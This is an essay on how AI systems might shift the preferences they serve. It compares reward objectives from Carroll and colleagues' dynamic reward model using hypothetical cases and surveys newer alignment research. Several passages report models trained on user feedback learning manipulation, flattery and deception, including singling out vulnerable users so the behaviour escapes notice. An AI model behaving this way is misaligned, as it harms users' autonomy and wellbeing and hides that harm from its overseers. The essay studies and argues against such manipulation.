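*Optimisation in manipulating humans*, an essay on AI control, proposes a test for whether a system is making people's preferences easier to satisfy, the danger that Wei Dai described. The test varies how many points the system gets for satisfying each preference. If doubling the points for prime numbers produces an Ana who loves primes, and doubling the points for music produces an Ana who loves music, then her final values evidently come from the system's settings. But the test fails for what the essay calls yes-men. With almost any settings, the system could gain by making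 Ana agree to whatever it suggested. The same compliant Ana would result each time, so the test would not reveal the manipulation.

### A model in which the standard can change

Engineers often describe a system that acts in steps as a Markov decision process. The system earns a reward at each step and tries to maximise the total, and the rule that sets the reward never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the rule change and let the system change it. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

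- *S* is the set of possible states of the outside world.
- *Θ* is the set of possible "cognitive states" of the person. Each one, θ, includes whatever affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions the system can take.
- *T*(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in world s with the person in state θ, leads to world s′ and state θ′.
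- *R*θ(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step as the person would score it in state θ.

*T* covers θ as well as s, so the system's actions can alter the person. Two versions of her can score the same event differently because *R* depends on θ.

In the main example, the system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In his natural state, Bob scores a step without conspiracy theories at 10 and a step with them at −100. After his conversion, he scores a step without them at −100 and a step with them at 100. Always showing him conspiracy theories is therefore best by his converted scores but not by his natural ones, under which it is best never to show them. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, since no course of action is best by every standard the person could come to have.

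Ana's case is ambiguous in the same way. Her earlier self scores a year of the unaltered life at 6 and a year of the rewired life at 2, while her later self scores them at 3 and 9. To fit her case into the model, we can assume that each step lasts a year and that the system either leaves her alone or rewires her during the first year. Her earlier self then scores that year, and whoever exists afterwards can score the rest.

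### Eight ways to choose a standard

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give such a system. In the table, θ₀ is the person at the start, θt at a given step and θH at the end.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Rewired against unaltered | Result for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | θ₀ throughout | 2 against 6 | Leave her alone |
| Final reward | θH, whoever that turns out to be | 9 against 6 | Rewire |
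| Real-time reward | θt at each step | 9 against 6, after the first year | Rewire |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the system | 2 against 6 | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | θt, but her values must develop as they would have without the system | Rewiring not allowed | Leave her alone |
| Myopic reward | The present self, looking one step ahead | 2 against 6 | Leave her alone |
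| Privileged reward | One standard, θ*, that the designers choose | 2 against 6, or 9 against 3 | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | Earlier self loses 4, later self gains 6 | Leave her alone |

If the designers choose the later self's values in advance, they are using a privileged reward, and rewiring Ana scores 9 against 3 for leaving her unaltered. The final-reward formula instead scores each course of action by the values of the self who exists at the end of it, so it compares the later self's 9 with the unaltered Ana's 6. Rewiring scores higher under both methods, but under the final-reward formula the system can also choose which self's values are used to score its actions.

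Five of the eight objectives protect Ana, but this result depends on when the system takes over. If it takes over a day after the surgeons have finished, the later self is θ₀, and the initial-reward objective favours keeping it as it is by 9 to 3. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If Bob has already been converted when the system takes over, a system with this objective would keep feeding him conspiracies and would convert him again if he recovered.

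A system that judges outcomes by a person's initial values can still change those values, and can leave the person miserable by the values they end up with. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. A system serving his initial ambition should push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would then score each step at −10. The natural-shifts objective gives the same bad result, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the system had done nothing.

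### How far ahead the system looks

Under the real-time objective, rewiring Ana scores higher than leaving her alone only over three years or more. Over two years, rewiring her yields 2 + 9 = 11, and leaving her alone yields 12. Over three years the totals are 20 and 18, and over 40 years they are 353 and 240. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

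One remedy is to make the system consider only the next step, which removes some reasons to manipulate people but makes the system ignore the later drawbacks of other manipulation. This works for Ana and for Bob, whose conversion also yields a gain only from the third step, but not for clickbait. A misleading headline wins a click now and makes the reader distrust later recommendations, so a system that considers only the next step will choose it, while one that looks further ahead will not. Ignoring later steps also makes a system worse at anything that takes time, such as teaching.

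Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already resemble some of these objectives, though they had to simplify each method to make the comparison. Recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the real-time objective because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots, people rate answers after reading them. This resembles the final-reward objective, and it rewards answers that persuade the rater through flattery or a confident tone. Engineers come close to the initial-reward objective if they first learn a user's preferences and then train a system to serve them over long conversations. A therapy chatbot built this way might encourage an unhealthy pattern of thought because the patient endorsed it on the first day.

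### Objectives that leave the system little to do

The constrained real-time objective forbids any influence on how a person's values develop, which would also rule out what most teachers and therapists do. In four of the paper's five examples, the best policy under this objective is to do nothing. In the fifth, it is to show ordinary news instead of clickbait.

ParetoUD is the paper's attempt to allow good influence without defining it. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy qualifies only if every self the person could become scores it at least as highly as inaction. The system must then choose a qualifying policy for which there is no alternative, also qualifying, that some self scores higher and no self scores lower. Ana's rewiring doesn't qualify because her earlier self would lose 4 points a year. Curing her toothaches would qualify if it raised both selves' scores.

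This rule gives each possible self a veto, including selves who will never exist. Suppose the system could get Ana tickets to more concerts, which would raise her own score from 6 to 7. A rewired Ana would find concerts tedious and score that life at 2 instead of 3. The rule then forbids the tickets because somebody could rewire her, even if nobody intends to. A system following this rule may do less for a person the more ways there are to change her. Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings inaction may be the only policy that satisfies the rule.

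Some pairs of cases also give a reason to doubt that any formula of this kind could work. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she is energised, she wants nudges, even for times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet most people are far more willing to let the trainer nudge Diana than to let a system convert Bob. Any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two alike. The same problem arises with Ana and Sharon, the depressed painter who doesn't want the medication that would help her. If Sharon's scores are 6 and 2 before treatment and 3 and 9 after it, a rule based on them can't distinguish relieving her illness from replacing a healthy person's values, as in Ana's case.

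The selves also cannot be trusted to settle the matter by scoring more carefully. If Ana knew the system would add up everyone's scores, she could lower her 2 to −1,000 to block the operation, and the later self could raise its 9 in response. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no natural end.

### What newer work has added

Much of the field still treats preferences as fixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people's preferences drift constantly, even while they label a long series of examples, but a reward model compresses everything they care about into a single number. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), people's goals can change significantly over months of use, but most training methods and metrics for language models don't account for this.

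Some recent models allow a person's preferences to change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), an assistant repeatedly acts for a human whose preference may be different in every round. The assistant sees what the human does but not the preference behind it, and both receive a reward based on that round's preference. This real-time standard suits someone who wants coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday, but an algorithm can keep up with changing preferences very well without anyone having decided whether the changes were good.

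Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build directly on Carroll and colleagues' model. They regard influence as natural and unavoidable, and they object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. In their version the system still tries to increase a person's wellbeing, which includes both her satisfaction and objective aspects of flourishing, but it must estimate this imperfectly and respect five limits:

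- *Inner coherence*: it must not create too much conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back from the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with the course it took.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences must not end up too far from where a baseline policy would have left them.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it must not increase the factual errors that shape her preferences.
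- *Empowerment*: the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

Ana's rewiring could pass at least three of these. The later self may have no inner conflicts and no false beliefs. It will also approve of the change, which counts as endorsement because Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the values a person has at the end. Empowerment counts against an irreversible operation, but a cleverer later self might have more options than Ana did. That leaves bounded influence as the main ground for objecting to the rewiring.

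Kanwal and Tran's definition of this limit has two gaps. They mean to restrict the speed of change as well as its size, but their formula only caps how far a person's preferences may be from the baseline at any step, so a system could reach the cap on the first day. The formula also compares average preferences, so a system with an even chance of making Ana a recluse or a socialite might show no divergence from the baseline, because the two changes cancel out. Designers could fix both gaps by measuring each step and each possible outcome separately. Choosing the baseline is a deeper problem. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for a tutoring system might be what a human tutor would do, and they admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where someone's existing path involves addiction or violence. Sharon's depression seems to be a similar case.

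*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, examines the opposite danger of holding people to their old values. It models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. At each step, a person's values move partly towards what her circumstances call for and partly towards the assistant's stored picture of her. The assistant updates that picture at a rate λ and pulls her towards it with strength α.

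If we ignore chance and social influence and assume that circumstances drift steadily, these equations imply that Ana will lag behind her circumstances 1 + α/λ times as far as she would without the assistant. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.1, she lags three times as far. She may not notice, because in the model people keep using an assistant as long as it matches their own values, even if both are out of date. So an assistant devoted to Ana's present values would slow the ordinary changes she would otherwise go through in 40 years, and would therefore not be neutral.

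Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people's values change. In their model, they assume that circumstances determine a best set of values, though they deny that conforming is always right. An assistant that quickly accepts a person's new values will also accept the ones it caused.

### Looking behind the preferences

If the scores can't distinguish Diana from Bob, the system needs to know something about where a preference came from and why the person holds it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes this point about moral judgments that shift over time. Engineers should give people's later answers more weight if those answers reflect better-formed views, but use methods that tolerate noise if the answers merely fluctuate. To choose between these approaches, they need to know what produces the change.

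In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) think preferences are the wrong starting point. A ranking of A over B looks the same whether it comes from love, addiction or social pressure. Economists have tried to exclude preferences formed in bad conditions, but someone then has to decide which conditions are bad, and the ranking doesn't contain that information. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which would record what people care about and how those concerns support one another. For example, an assistant helping a user with her health might learn that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. Such a model should also distinguish changes in values that a person would endorse after reconsidering what matters from changes produced by manipulation.

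This describes what is wrong with Ana's rewiring better than any total of her scores. She hasn't reconsidered anything; the surgeons have replaced the values she would have used to do so. But Edelman and colleagues say their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. It could also approve the rewired values, a failure they hope to avoid. The later self might care about understanding and honesty, and explain how each supports the other, so a model would find nothing wrong with her present values unless it also examined their history.

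Another option is to give the system a floor, meaning a minimum set of values that no preference can override. *Position* (2026) argues that this is better than aligning AI to people's existing preferences, which would strengthen whatever values and beliefs a culture already has, including favouritism towards one's own group and the belief that one person's gain must be another's loss. Critics may say that a floor imposes alien values on a coherent culture. The paper replies that AI can't be neutral, because it will either reinforce or destabilise the values that keep bad institutions in place. This reply is somewhat persuasive where people broadly agree that an institution is bad. It is less useful in Ana's case, since her two selves could both be honest, fair and peaceable. A floor might stop the surgeons from making her cruel, but they could still replace everything else about her.

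*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, sets out criteria for deciding whether a chatbot has distorted a user's values. A change doesn't count as distortion if the user reflects on what the model said, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically hers. It also doesn't count if the model helped her articulate values she already had, or corrected a factual mistake on which her old view depended. Ana's later self would certainly feel that its values were its own, but the change would still fail the first test because no reflection led from the old values to the new ones.

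### How much AI systems change people now

No AI system has done to anyone what the surgeons would do to Ana, but there is good evidence that training can reward manipulation. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to detect from the models' average behaviour. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how much real people would have changed.

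In a milder case outside the laboratory, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the updated model flattered people. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

Experiments with people have mostly measured opinions, and Tomašev and colleagues cite several. Writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted participants' views on policy. GPT-4, given basic demographic facts about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time. Short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. That last change runs in the opposite direction from Bob's. If the AI gave accurate evidence, the change would count as correcting a mistake under almost any of the proposals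 above, so influence alone is a poor measure of harm.

The larger studies of effects on how people feel concern social media. Kanwal and Tran describe one in which Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw, and the emotions in their own posts shifted. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported higher wellbeing. They had presumably chosen to use the site every day, so a system that counted their use as satisfaction would have misjudged what was good for them.

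All this is far less than a change in anyone's core values. A person who changes her opinion on one policy keeps nearly all of her psychological ties to her earlier self, so McMahan's multiplier would hardly change. Repeated influence over years could add up to more, but experiments lasting a few weeks can't measure that.

### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate requests, without being paternalistic. It says Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest, and that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but relying on Claude to write it may not serve someone who has said she wants to improve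 her skills. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or would expect them to be upset if they found out.

The versions of OpenAI's Model Spec published in late 2025 forbid a model to steer users to pursue its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. They also rule out flattery and tell models to support people's ties with others instead of fostering isolation or emotional dependence. These rules concern a model's aims and methods more than what the user would endorse.

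Both documents deal with conversation, not brain surgery, but they can be applied to Ana. Rewiring her would break OpenAI's rule if the system chose her new values for its own convenience, but might not if it sincerely aimed at her happiness. Anthropic's appeal to reflection leaves open the familiar question of whose reflection counts, since Ana would reject the new life and the later self would endorse it. The disclosure test is more helpful, but only if it is applied before the operation. The system would then have to tell Ana exactly what it plans to change and why, and she would be upset. After the operation the test would be useless, because a contented later self would not be upset by anything it learned.

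### Keeping the score separate from the permission

Designers could go further and stop treating Ana's welfare as a single number for the system to maximise. A system has to decide both how well she is doing and whether it may change her. If her welfare alone determined whether it may change her, any system that could make her later self content would be permitted to change her.

An AI system should count the welfare of whoever exists now. If someone has already rewired Ana, the system should count the later self's pain and pleasure, even though a surgeon gave that self its values. But the system should get no credit for satisfying preferences that it created. It would then record no gain from raising Ana's score of 6 to the later self's 9, and would lose its reason to prefer a person who is easier to please. This would be hard to build, because engineers would have to work out which preferences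 the system caused, including those it caused by accident.

Before an AI system makes any deep change to a person, it should need that person's informed agreement to the final state, not just to the next step. The system must not have induced the request, or it could make the person compliant first and ask afterwards. Someone outside the system would have to check both conditions. Agreement alone wouldn't show that the change was good for the person, so the outsider should also look for evidence of the later self's state that the system didn't produce.

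Like any rule that requires consent, this one would stop a system from treating Sharon. The system could still explain the medication to her accurately, answer her questions and suggest that she talk to people who have taken it. If what she learned changed her mind, *Who's in Charge?* would count that as genuine learning. Some people in her position will still refuse and be worse off for it. That seems a smaller risk than letting a system that benefits from people being contented decide who they should become.
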